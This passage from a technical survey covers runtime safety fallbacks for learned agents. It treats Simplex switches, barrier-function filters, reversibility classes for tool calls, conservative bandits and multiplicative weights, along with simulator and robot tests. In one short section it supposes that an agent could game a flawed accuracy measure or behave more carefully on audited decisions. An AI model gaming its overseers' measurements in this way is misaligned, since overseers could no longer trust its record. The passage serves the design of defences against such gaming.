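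A safety filter adjusts the agent's action instead of handing over the whole task. The simplest filters do this abruptly. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes a "least-restrictive" filter, which does not intervene until a violation is imminent and then substitutes the backup's action. Smoother filters use a control barrier function, which measures the remaining safety margin and is zero or positive in safe states. According to the survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), every safe state must allow some action that keeps the margin's rate of change at or above −α(margin), where α is an increasing function that equals zero when the margin is zero. The margin may therefore shrink, but the maximum rate falls to zero as the margin does. The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the one the agent proposed.

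For the vehicle, the margin is the gap minus the braking distance. Suppose checks are continuous and the margin may shrink by at most half its current size per second. At a speed of 20 m/s and a gap of 80 m, the margin is 40 m. It may therefore shrink by 20 m per second, which is how fast it shrinks without braking, so the filter does nothing. If the vehicle were still travelling at 20 m/s when the gap was 60 m, the filter would brake at 2.5 m/s², and at a gap of 40 m it would brake fully. Passengers get a gentler ride than with the switch, but the filter intervenes earlier.

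Filters also have problems. Jäger and colleagues note that small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly, which makes the machine jerk and wears out its motors. The filter may also have to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and for complicated machines it may not find a solution in time, or there may be no solution.

A design from October 2026 keeps several verified backups. For example, one path-following controller may recover from a large deviation, while another is faster but can recover only from a smaller region. The agent may act as long as at least one backup could recover from the result. After a backup takes over, it can hand control to a faster one once the robot enters that backup's region. The number of switches is limited because each switch goes to a backup with a shorter guaranteed recovery time.

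The design also adapts the recoverable region to the path ahead. The region is larger if the backup only has to handle the bends expected during the recovery, instead of every possible bend. A larger region gives the agent more freedom, but the design must also assume that the robot can predict those bends. The robot estimates them from nearby points on its route, and according to the paper, averaging over too many points can hide a sharp turn.

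Large systems may need several switches that work together. Phan and colleagues describe a rover whose planning backup sends it back to the last charging station when the battery runs low. This is safe only if the way back uses no more energy than the way out. The navigation backup guarantees that, but the unverified navigation controller doesn't, so planning and navigation must switch to their backups at the same time.

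### Returning control to the agent

In the traditional Simplex design, the backup stays in control permanently once it has taken over. Restoring the agent as soon as its actions pass the safety check again can cause rapid switching between the two.

In the braking example, the backup takes over at 20 m/s with a gap of 48 m. After one second of braking, the vehicle is moving at 15 m/s and the gap is 30.5 m. At this speed the agent needs a gap of only 30 m, so it gets control back. If it continues at 15 m/s, the gap shrinks to 23 m in half a second and the backup has to take over again. Every switch passes the safety check, so the vehicle doesn't crash, but its passengers feel the brakes go on, off and on again.

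Phan and colleagues propose two stricter conditions for returning control to the agent. The decision module can simulate the agent for several steps and return control only if no new switch would occur in that time. In the braking example, one extra step would show that the agent should not yet have control. Alternatively, the module can wait until the system is a set distance from the switching boundary. Neither condition affects safety as long as the agent's next action also passes the ordinary check, so engineers can choose them for performance.

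Neural Simplex also retrains the agent while the backup is in control. The agent keeps proposing actions that the machine doesn't carry out, and a simulation calculates where each would have led. The training algorithm penalises unrecoverable actions and rewards safe ones that perform well. The penalties seem to help. In a pendulum test, agents trained on the backup's substitute actions proposed an unrecoverable action in every trial, while those trained with penalties never did. The safety proof doesn't depend on successful retraining, because the decision module still checks every action.

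### Recoverable regions for emails and payments

Simplex applies fairly directly to language models that help control machines. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose it as the runtime layer for vehicles and drones that use such models. In *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), learned agents propose actions in engineering and space operations, a rules engine acts as the decision module, and the final decision rests on validated physical calculations. In both cases, physics can help define the recoverable region.

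An agent that answers emails or pays suppliers has no equations of motion. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting such safety methods to language-model agents an open question, because these agents fail through faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware or explicit program errors. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model advice in industry, borrows the separation between an untrusted proposer and a trusted judge but states that it doesn't inherit Simplex's formal guarantees.

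The method does work for some rules about money. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines safety by outcomes, such as whether a shopping agent keeps the user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. Suppose a firm has $50,000 in its account, must pay $30,000 in wages on Friday, and never wants its balance to fall below $5,000. Its agent can spend up to $15,000 on suppliers before then. A decision module can reject any payment that would take total spending over this limit, and the backup is to stop paying suppliers. The recoverable region is as clear here as it is for the vehicle, but the rule doesn't ensure that the money goes to a genuine supplier.

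Stopping isn't always a safe backup. Pandya and colleagues therefore train a second policy to steer the agent back to safety and a monitor to predict whether recovery is still possible. Both are learned approximations, so they don't have the guarantee of a verified backup.

For many office tasks, the practical question is whether someone can undo the action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the party responsible must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A sent email fails the last condition, even if the sender can delete the message. Restoration can also do harm. If the agent creates a database table and a colleague adds a row, deleting the table restores the database's earlier state but destroys the colleague's work.

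The scheme has five classes, from R0, which includes calls that only read data, to R4, which includes deliberate disclosure to outsiders. Of the 536 software tools classified, 115 were in R4. A reviewer working with AI suggestions later rated 148 tools and matched the original class for only 75, usually choosing a more cautious class for the rest. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as an effect, for example whether an automatic notification makes an otherwise reversible change irreversible. Measurement can't settle that question the way a track test can settle a disagreement about a vehicle's braking distance.

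Payments are similarly hard to classify. *Task-State Governance* (2026) separates reversible actions from those that someone can offset afterwards, for example by sending a cancellation, and classes completed financial settlements as irreversible. The retailer might recover a mistaken refund by asking the customer to return it, but this isn't dependable in the way a vehicle's brakes are.

An operator can make more actions recoverable by delaying their effects. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a buffer that holds reversible changes until they have passed an audit. The retailer could hold each refund for a day before paying it. If CUSUM detected a doubled error rate within half a day, as in the ideal case, staff could still stop all the refunds approved since the decline began. If a small daily audit took nine days to detect it, the retailer would already have paid most of the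 mistaken refunds.

*Soteria* (2026) instead verifies the agent's whole plan before the agent uses any tool. An agent that checks one action at a time might cancel a customer's flight and only then discover that the rules don't allow it to book a replacement. Blocking the booking would follow the rules but leave the customer without a flight. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah and Sah (2026) tested two fairly small models and found that blocking unsafe actions rarely led them to complete the task safely.

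### Probabilistic guarantees for language-model agents

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) replaces equations of motion with probabilities estimated from logs. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent can write files and whether it is in a protected folder. Each combination of answers is a state. A filter lists the tool calls permitted in each state, always including HALT, which hands control to a person and ends the task.

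An algorithm then works backwards from the end of the task. For each state, it calculates the risk of irreversible harm if the agent always made the most dangerous permitted call:

risk with *k* steps left = the highest value, among permitted calls, of the expected risk with *k* − 1 steps left

Because the probabilities are only estimated from logs, the algorithm uses the worst values consistent with the data. This gives an upper limit on the risk, at a chosen level of confidence, for any agent that stays within the filter. As with Simplex, a firm can replace the agent without repeating the calculation. In a test with seven controllers, the filter allowed no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes.

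The method can need a lot of data. Suppose a call has two possible results, one of them harmful, and the logs contain 10,000 uses of the call without harm. If the certificate covers 100 combinations of state and call at 95% confidence, the upper bound on the risk of harm is still about 2% per call. For an agent that could make the call 20 times, the bound on the total risk is about 34%. Reducing the bound to 0.1% per call would take about four million logged uses, so the filter would probably forbid the call.

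The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts include everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next, that engineers have listed every possible result of each call, and that HALT is always safe. The last assumption is reasonable for an agent that organises files but not for one that schedules hospital beds.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that a single check can't cover everything, because the necessary information arrives at different times. They propose one layer that compares the plan with the user's intent and the rules, a second that checks whether current conditions permit it, and a third that monitors its execution. If each layer's guarantee holds with 99% probability, all three hold together with at least 97% probability, even if their failures are related. But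 nobody knows how to estimate these probabilities reliably for language-model agents, and a firm would have to re-estimate them after changing the model.

The paper also points out that a vehicle's margin can be measured in metres, but researchers have no comparable measure of how close an email is to being unacceptable. A small change in wording can reverse an email's meaning, while a complete rewrite may leave it unchanged. A filter that relies on a gradually shrinking margin therefore lacks the measurement it needs.

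*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes mandatory conditions instead of a margin. An agent preparing a medication order, for example, would need an up-to-date medication list and the approval of a qualified clinician. If the list is outdated, the system refreshes it and tries again. If no clinician is available in time, the system postpones the order or stops, and a high score on other measures can't make up for the missing approval. Simplex uses a safety rule about a modelled environment to decide when to switch, whereas these conditions also cover the quality of the evidence and the availability of reviewers. The conditions protect only against problems that somebody has thought to check for. When another company's model, which had not seen the checks, wrote 79 artificial failures, the system allowed 35 of the faulty actions.

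## Mathematical results on limiting an agent's influence

Runtime assurance enforces safety rules but doesn't respond to a decline in performance. Other mathematical methods make an agent's influence depend on its results, using a performance budget, a confidence weight or multiplicative weights, which shift decisions towards whichever option has made fewer mistakes. Theorems show that these methods limit the losses from relying on a bad agent, provided that someone can measure its performance.

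### A performance budget

In a bandit problem, which takes its name from slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the result of the one it chose. Standard methods try every option often enough to find the best, and this can be expensive at first. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, added a floor that the system must respect after every decision *t*:

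total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × *t* × μ₀

Here μ₀ is the baseline's average reward per decision, and α is the fraction of that reward the firm is willing to lose. The performance budget is the left side minus the right. Each baseline decision adds αμ₀ to the budget on average, while a sufficiently bad agent reduces it.

Their method, Conservative UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), goes through four steps for each decision:

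1. Calculate a confidence interval for each option's average reward from the results so far.
2. Select the option with the highest upper limit. This will be either a good option or one with too few results to judge.
3. Work out what the budget would be after using that option, counting the options other than the baseline at their lower limits.
4. If this pessimistic budget is at least zero, use the option. Otherwise, use the baseline.

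With high probability, the floor then holds at every moment. If the firm doesn't know the baseline's true average, a variant of the method also estimates it, with little additional loss.

Wu and colleagues compare this with a naive method that uses only the baseline until it has saved enough to cover all the losses that later learning could cause. They measure cost by regret, the shortfall compared with using the best option from the start. With *K* alternatives and *n* decisions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the worst-case regrets are:

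- naive method: √(*Kn*) / (αμ₀)
- Conservative UCB: √(*Kn*) + *K* / (αμ₀)

The floor multiplies the naive method's regret but only adds a term to Conservative UCB's. For one alternative, a million decisions, a 1% tolerance and a baseline that is right 92% of the time, the expression for the naive method is about 109,000 and the one for Conservative UCB is about 1,109. These figures show how the bounds scale and don't forecast the retailer's losses. Wu and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid the added term in the worst case.

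If α is too large, the budget can fail to throttle an agent that performs worse than the rules. Suppose the refund agent has fallen to 90% accuracy and the rules are still right 92% of the time. A 10% tolerance puts the floor at 0.90 × 0.92, or 82.8%, so the budget never throttles the agent, although it makes 20 more mistakes a day than the rules. The tolerance would allow 172 mistakes a day, more than twice as many as the rules make.

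With a 1% tolerance the floor is 91.08%. Each agent decision now costs the budget 0.0108 on average, and each baseline decision earns 0.0092. A simple rule that uses the agent whenever the budget allows would therefore give it this share of decisions:

0.0092 / (0.0092 + 0.0108) = 46%

The system would make about 89 mistakes a day, compared with 80 if the rules decided everything. A learning algorithm would do better, because it would eventually have enough data to show that the agent is worse than the rules, and would then stop choosing the agent even when the budget allowed it. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around a measured accuracy of 90% excludes 92% after about 860 decisions. Conservative UCB would need more decisions, because its intervals are wider so that they hold at every moment.

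A budget that counts from the first day can also let an agent keep deciding long after its accuracy has dropped. If the agent had been 95% accurate for 30 days before its decline, it would have built up a surplus of 1,176 correct decisions. At 90% accuracy it would use up an average of 0.0108 of that surplus per decision, so it could go on deciding every request for 109 days before the budget ran out. The floor would hold throughout, because it compares totals since the first day. CUSUM avoids this problem by not letting its score fall below zero, and the retailer could similarly cap the surplus. With a cap of 20, the budget would run out in just under two days at 90% accuracy and in about eight hours at 85%. An agent that was still 95% accurate would almost never use it up by chance.

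Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, found that Conservative UCB uses the baseline for too long because its estimate of past rewards is too low. They tightened the bound on total past reward and let the method choose the most promising of the safe options. In simulations with ten options, these changes reduced regret by more than half in every problem tested.

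They also considered a manager who checks the floor only at intervals. Suppose the retailer checks once a week, after 7,000 requests. With a 1% tolerance, the 90% agent could still make 46% of the week's decisions, about 3,220, but it could make them all in the first three or four days, which would provide evidence for a learning rule sooner.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) replaces the estimates with the rewards actually received. Its method uses an alternative only if the total would stay above the floor even after the worst possible result. The floor then holds with certainty, but the proof assumes that every baseline decision earns at least a known positive amount. A refund rule that is sometimes wrong doesn't meet this condition, because a wrong decision earns nothing.

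All these methods assume that the baseline works as well after the agent has acted as it did before. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020), which covers longer-running tasks, explains why this may be false. An agent can leave the system in a state that the baseline would never have reached, so going back to the baseline may not rebuild the budget. For example, if a lenient refund agent has attracted fraudsters, the old rules will face more fraud than they did when they were right 92% of the time.

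### Multiplicative weights

A performance budget needs a tolerance and treats the baseline as special. Multiplicative weights treat all options alike. In the version in *Private Learning Implies Online Learning* (2019), every option starts with a weight of 1, and the weight shrinks after each loss:

new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss)

The loss lies between 0 and 1, and the step size η sets how much each result changes the weights. The system then chooses an option with probability proportional to its weight.

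Suppose the retailer uses a step size of 0.02 and counts each mistake as a loss of 1. Auditors check what both the agent and the rules would have decided on all 1,000 daily requests. The agent is 95% accurate for two days and then falls to 85%.

| Day | Agent's mistakes | Rules' mistakes | Agent's share at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 80 | 65% |
| 2 | 50 | 80 | 77% |
| 3 | 150 | 80 | 45% |
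| 4 | 150 | 80 | 17% |
| 5 | 150 | 80 | 5% |

*Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* (2022) gives the standard bound on regret for *N* options and *T* decisions:

regret ≤ ln(*N*)/η + η*T*

A small step size makes the first term large because the system is slow to leave a bad option, while a large step size makes the second term large because the system overreacts to chance. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, showed that the exact worst-case regret is √(*T* ln(*N*)/2). For two options and 10,000 requests, that is about 59, so over ten days the retailer could expect at most 59 more mistakes than the better option would have made alone, whatever the pattern of mistakes.

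This guarantee is weaker for an agent that deteriorates, because it compares the system with the best single option over the whole period. If the agent's accuracy fell to 85% after 30 good days, its weight would be so far ahead that its share would take about 13 days to fall to half. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (2015) describes a remedy in which every option also receives a small fixed fraction of the total weight after each update. No weight then gets close to zero, and the regret bound applies to shorter periods as well. If the retailer redistributed 0.01% of the total weight after every request, the rules would keep about 8% of the weight while the agent performed well, and the agent's share would fall to half in under two days after the same drop in accuracy.

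### The confidence weight

When an agent controls a machine, the system can mix the agent's action with the baseline's instead of choosing one of them. *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studies machines that follow known linear equations but also experience disturbances, such as gusts of wind. An AI model predicts the disturbances, and a confidence weight *w* sets how much the controller relies on those predictions, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

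They measure performance by the competitive ratio, which is the controller's cost divided by the lowest cost that perfect foresight would allow. A ratio of 1 is ideal. One of their bounds has this form, where *e* is the prediction error relative to the lowest possible cost and *h* and *C* depend on the machine:

competitive ratio ≤ 1 + *h* × (*w*² × *e* + (1 − *w*)²/*C*)

The first term in the brackets is the loss from trusting bad predictions, and the second is the loss from ignoring good ones. The table gives their sum when *C* is 1.

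| Confidence weight | Perfect predictions (*e* = 0) | Moderate error (*e* = 1) | Large error (*e* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No fixed weight is best in every column, because a controller that gets the full benefit of a good model is also exposed to a bad one. In this example the best weight is 1/(1 + *e*), but nobody knows *e* in advance. The 2021 paper proposes a self-tuning controller that keeps choosing the weight that would have worked best so far. If the disturbances and predictions don't vary too much over time, its competitive ratio stays bounded however wrong the predictions are.

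The paper also shows why a hard switch can look better in theory than in use. A controller can follow the predictions until their accumulated error passes a tiny threshold and then ignore them permanently. It performs perfectly with perfect predictions and almost as well as possible with terrible ones, so it meets both usual definitions of success. But one small error makes it discard a model that is still very useful. The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) warns more generally that the best available combination of guarantees for perfect and terrible predictions may be a poor guide to performance when errors are small.

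### How blending two good controllers can fail

Mixing two controllers' actions can make a system unstable even if each controller would stabilise it alone. *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear systems with more than one state variable and full control over them. For almost any stabilising controller and any fixed weight strictly between 0 and 1, there is a second stabilising controller that makes the weighted mixture unstable.

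For example, suppose a machine's state consists of two numbers, (*x*, *y*), and both should be zero. Under the agent, the matrix (0 3; 0 0) turns (*x*, *y*) into (3*y*, 0). Under the baseline, the matrix (0 0; 3 0) turns (*x*, *y*) into (0, 3*x*).

| Step | Agent alone | Baseline alone | Equal blend | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 0) |
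| 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (2.25, 2.25) | (0, 9) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (3.38, 3.38) | (27, 0) |

Either controller brings the state to zero in two steps if it runs uninterrupted. The equal blend grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step, because each controller adds to the variable that the other removes. Alternating between them is even worse, because each switch comes just before the step that would have reached zero. A minimum dwell time of two steps would fix the alternation but not the blend.

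The blend is unstable for any fixed weight between about 0.13 and 0.87. A throttle that gradually lowered the agent's weight to 0.5 and held it there would therefore combine two safe controllers into an unsafe system.

The 2022 paper's adaptive rule avoids this by lowering the weight at every step instead of holding it at an intermediate value. The weight starts at 1 and falls by at least a fixed amount each step, or by more if the observed results justify it, until the machine reaches its target or the weight reaches zero. In the example, lowering the weight by 0.1 per step lets the state grow to about 21 before the baseline brings it to zero. Lowering it by 0.25 per step limits the peak to about 8. The stability proof also covers machines whose deviation from the linear equations is small enough. In an electric vehicle charging test, the rule did better than the learned controller alone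 after the pandemic changed demand.

Because the weight can only fall, the rule has no way to restore the agent. Li (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Control*, removes this restriction. The controller mixes the AI model's predictions with default predictions and then calculates a single action from the mixture, instead of averaging two actions that may conflict. When the true values arrive some steps later, it compares them with both sets of predictions and moves the weight up or down. If *a* is the total error of the AI model's predictions and *b* that of the defaults, the bound on the controller's cost includes the term:

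*a* × *b* / (*a* + *b*)

This is always smaller than both *a* and *b*, so one good source of predictions is enough to keep it low. With a default error of 100, it is about 1 if the model's error is 1 and about 99 if the model's error is 10,000. But the method needs a mathematical model of the machine, and it can't use an agent that proposes actions without giving predictions.

Engineers can also choose controllers that are safe to mix. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) applies this approach to traffic lights. A learned program sets the weights among several versions of an established control method. The paper proves that queues remain stable for any weights the program chooses, provided that traffic stays within the network's capacity, so the proof still holds if the program is retrained or replaced.

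### Too little evidence to recover

A throttle that works well may leave the agent with too few decisions to show that it has recovered. Du and colleagues note that baseline decisions give a bandit method no information about which alternative is best. A method that assumes fixed success rates is also unlikely to retry an option it has rejected, even if engineers have since repaired it.

With multiplicative weights, a bad record can have the same effect. If the refund agent were 85% accurate for 30 days and then returned to 95%, it would need about 70 days to regain half of the decisions. Redistributing 0.01% of the total weight after every request would shorten the recovery to about four days. Both figures assume auditors keep checking the agent's answers on every request, including those the rules decide.

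If auditors can't do that, the firm can reserve some live traffic for trials. Suppose the retailer sends a random 5% of requests, or 50 a day, to the throttled agent. While the agent is 85% accurate, the trials cause 3.5 extra mistakes a day. A CUSUM test designed to detect recovery from 85% to 95% accuracy, while allowing one mistaken restoration per 10,000 trial decisions, would need about 180 decisions. That takes nearly four days at 50 trials a day and 18 days at ten.

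Trials become more complicated if engineers have several repaired versions to compare. Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer (2026), in *SHPRR*, studied how to find the best candidate when total losses against a known baseline must never exceed a fixed budget. Their method tests all the candidates equally, drops the worse half and repeats. Results above the baseline refill the budget. Losses are largest at the beginning, when the bad candidates are still being tested, so the method can allot more of the budget to the early rounds. With eight candidates and a budget of 30 extra mistakes, its most front-loaded setting would allow about 17 in the first round, 9 in the second and 4 in the third. In their experiments, this approach matched or beat methods that divide the budget evenly.

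The baseline's own decisions can sometimes supply the missing evidence. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, consider actions made up of several parts, such as a route made up of roads. If the baseline uses every road at least occasionally, its trips give information about routes it never takes. Their method, DUET, starts by giving the learner and the baseline equal weight. If the learner stays within an allowance for losses and the baseline does much worse than the best fixed action, DUET doubles the learner's weight. If the learner exceeds its allowance, DUET raises the allowance but restarts with a smaller weight. The expected loss relative to the baseline grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions.

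Hu and colleagues also prove that if the baseline leaves some options untried, keeping losses against it that low can force losses against the best action to grow almost in proportion to time. For example, if the refund rules refused every claim without a photograph, a retailer that relied on later outcomes would never learn which of those claims it should have paid, and a very cautious throttle might never let the agent find out.

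### Gamed and noisy measurements

The theorems' guarantees apply only to the quantity the firm measures. If the retailer judged accuracy by customers' appeals, which miss wrongful payments, an agent could get an almost perfect score by paying every claim. A performance budget would then show a growing surplus, and multiplicative weights would give the agent more influence.

Randomness is a partial defence. The proofs for DUET assume that an opponent may know the probability of each action but not the outcome of the random draw. This assumption would fail if the agent handled all claims that arrived at night, because fraudsters could learn to submit theirs then. The retailer should therefore allocate requests at random. It should also choose which decisions to audit only after the agent has made them, so that the agent can't be more careful with the audited ones.

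Some methods also tolerate some false data. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) proves that an adaptive form of multiplicative weights performs as well as any method can when an opponent has altered some of the losses, no matter how much the opponent altered them. This doesn't solve the problem with appeals, where the measurement always leaves out the same kind of mistake.

Honest measurements can still be noisy, and noise has its own cost. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) proves a lower bound for a learner that sees only noisy readings of whether it is exceeding a limit. If *B* is the total excess it may accumulate over *T* rounds and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, some problem forces a regret of at least:

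(*T*/4) × exp(−4*B*²/(σ²*T*))

For 10,000 rounds and a σ of 1, the minimum regret is about 46 if the learner may exceed the limit by 100 in total, but about 2,400 if it may exceed it by only 10. The proof compares two cases, and in one of them no action can rebuild the budget. The refund retailer can rebuild its budget, because each decision made by the rules adds 0.0092 on average. But this advantage shrinks as the tolerance approaches zero, so a strict floor combined with poor measurements could leave the agent with almost no decisions to make.

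Staff may also find it easier to compare two answers than to score one. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) adapts the performance budget to such comparisons. In one simulation, the conservative method's total never fell below 99.1% of the baseline's, and its regret was 1.39 times that of the same method without a floor. Always using the baseline produced 3.5 times the conservative method's regret.

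### Rare disasters

An agent's average cost per request can look low until its first rare, expensive error. Suppose an ordinary refund mistake costs $40, so the agent's mistakes cost $2.00 per request at 95% accuracy and the rules' mistakes cost $3.20. But in one request out of 50,000, the agent also misreads an amount and pays out $100,000. That adds $2.00 per request, which makes the agent more expensive than the rules. At 1,000 requests a day, there is a 55% chance that a month will pass without such an error, and the agent will appear to deserve more influence throughout that month.

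*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) observes that nearly all learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much damage. The proof for multiplicative weights, for example, requires every loss to lie between 0 and 1, where 1 is the largest possible loss. The guarantee of at most 59 extra losses in 10,000 requests therefore allows extra losses of up to 59 times that maximum, or $5.9 million if one mistake can cost $100,000.

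Capping the size of each action makes the guarantee useful again. If the agent can't pay more than $500 without approval, the same bound becomes $29,500. The misread amounts then add only one cent per request to the agent's average cost. Unlike a performance trigger, the cap works from the first request and needs no evidence about how often disasters happen.

A firm can also set a standard for each action instead of for the running total. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the expected reward of every action to be at least a fixed fraction of the baseline's. An agent then can't use a surplus from many good decisions to offset one that is likely to be terrible. But an expected reward is an average over possible outcomes, so the firm would still need the cap. Du and colleagues offer a version of their method that penalises variable results,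 but it can't learn about a kind of disaster that has not yet occurred.

Some harmful actions, such as sending an email that discloses a secret, have no size that a firm could limit. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proposes that the agent ask a designated supervisor in such cases instead of learning by trial and error. This requires the agent to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, in addition to the usual conditions for relying on a person.

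## Experiments in simulators and on test systems

Proofs about fallbacks rely on assumptions that may not hold on a real machine, and few proofs cover language-model agents. So engineers also test their designs by fault injection, in which they cause a known fault at a chosen moment and record how the system responds. They can then repeat the run without the fallback to see what difference it made. The comparison is fair only if both runs have the same fault, so experimenters often generate faults from a fixed random seed.

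### Aircraft with an unreliable backup

Black-Box Simplex stores a backup plan that has passed a safety check, so it should keep a machine safe even if the agent and the backup controller are both wrong. Mehmood and colleagues tested this with simulated F-16 aircraft that started evenly spaced around a circle. The agent told each one to fly straight across, so they would all have met in the middle. The backup controller used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for drones. Engineers had mostly analysed that system with two aircraft, but here it had to handle up to 15.

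| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The decision module required aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. With three aircraft, the networks alone let some come within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision. With four, the networks alone kept the aircraft safely apart but sent them on long detours, whereas Black-Box Simplex let them fly closer to their direct routes.

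In a second test, 12 simulated robots crossed a circle to the opposite side. Mehmood and colleagues made both controllers unreliable by cutting short the calculations behind their plans. The module rejected the proposed plan ten times and used the stored one instead, and the agent later regained control. All the robots arrived, and no pair came closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum of 1.7.

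The aircraft tests couldn't reveal errors in the module's model of flight, because the same model simulated the flights. Computing time could also be a problem. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so checking a 60-second plan for 15 aircraft in turn would take about 16 seconds. The system chose a new action every two seconds, so a real system would need faster or parallel computation to avoid relying on stored plans most of the time.

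### A delivery robot with reversed steering

Jäger and colleagues tested what happens when the model is wrong. Their wheeled robot had to stay within one metre of its path, as a parcel robot on a pavement might. They injected a fault that reversed the agent's steering, and the decision module had to hand control to a verified path-following controller in time. They ran the tests on the physical robot and in two simulators, the more realistic of which added wheel slip and noisy sensors.

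The table shows the robot's largest distance from its path, depending on how far ahead the module predicted. The two right-hand columns cover circular paths.

| Prediction time | Equations only | Realistic simulator | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | – | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | – | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | – | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

In the realistic simulator, half a second appeared to be enough. On the physical robot, however, a version with two backups broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions at that setting. The violations occurred when the robot switched straight to the faster backup. The same version had no violations in 28 interventions in the simulator, although on a different path. A design that fails in 7% of interventions would have about a 13% chance of getting through 28 without a violation, so the simulator result was weaker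 evidence than it appeared.

Jäger and colleagues then set the prediction time to 0.6 seconds and used a more realistic agent, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot never strayed more than 0.41 m from its path. The backup took over three times, for about a second at most, not counting brief activations at the start and end of the route. The module's slowest decision in the circular tests took 4.1 milliseconds, well within the 50 available.

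### A confidence weight during COVID-19

Li and colleagues first tested their adaptive confidence weight, which starts at full trust in the agent and can only fall, on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They combined ready-made learned controllers with a classical baseline that assumed the pole and cart had twice their true masses. When the pole started far from upright, two of the learned controllers became unstable, but the combined controller still stabilised the pole.

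The second test used a real disturbance instead of an injected fault. An agent learned to charge electric vehicles using a real garage's records from May to August 2019. Li and colleagues then tested it at a simulated site with five chargers, using records from three later periods. The pandemic had changed how many drivers came and when they arrived. The scores reward energy delivered and penalise unfinished charging and electricity costs.

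| Test period | Agent alone | Adaptive weight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–December 2019 | 1,602 | 1,489 | −7% |
| February–May 2020 | 766 | 840 | +10% |
| May–August 2021 | 1,540 | 1,951 | +27% |

The paper describes the first result as a match, but the adaptive controller scored 113 points less, so the protection lowered the score in normal times. At these scores, the protection would raise the average score if conditions like those of 2021 prevailed more than about a fifth of the time. The paper gives no charging score for the baseline alone, so the results don't show whether mixing the two controllers was better than switching to the baseline.

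### Traffic lights that lose their language model

Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, combine a learned traffic-light controller with a language model. An operator describes an emergency in ordinary words, and the language model turns the description into numbers that set which traffic the controller favours. If the language model is unavailable, the system sets those numbers to zero and switches to a simpler controller that considers only ordinary traffic. The paper proves a limit on the loss from dropping the emergency goal, but not on the further loss from using a simpler controller with less information.

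An ablation, which removes part of a system to measure its contribution, shows roughly how much is lost without the emergency goal. Over 1,000 simulated episodes, emergency vehicles waited an average of 23.5 seconds with the full system and 72.4 seconds without that goal. With fixed-time lights, they waited 91 seconds. Removing the goal slightly reduced the average wait for all vehicles, from 77.5 to 75.1 seconds. A trigger based on that average would therefore have registered a small improvement, even though emergency vehicles waited about three times as long.

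Based on these figures, and assuming the fallback performs like the version without the emergency goal, the average emergency wait would be roughly 28 seconds if the language model were unavailable in 10% of emergencies, 36 seconds at 25% and 48 seconds at 50%. This estimate covers only outages. If the language model misread an instruction and favoured the wrong road, this fallback wouldn't start, because the model would still be available.

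### Moving a conversation to another provider

*ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) studied what happens when one company's language model goes down mid-conversation and another company's model takes over. Pandey and Singh work for Metriqual, which operates a system for handling such switches. They used 150 artificial conversations that each began with a fact, such as the user's favourite cuisine, continued with unrelated talk and ended with a question about the fact. An injected fault blocked the first provider at that question.

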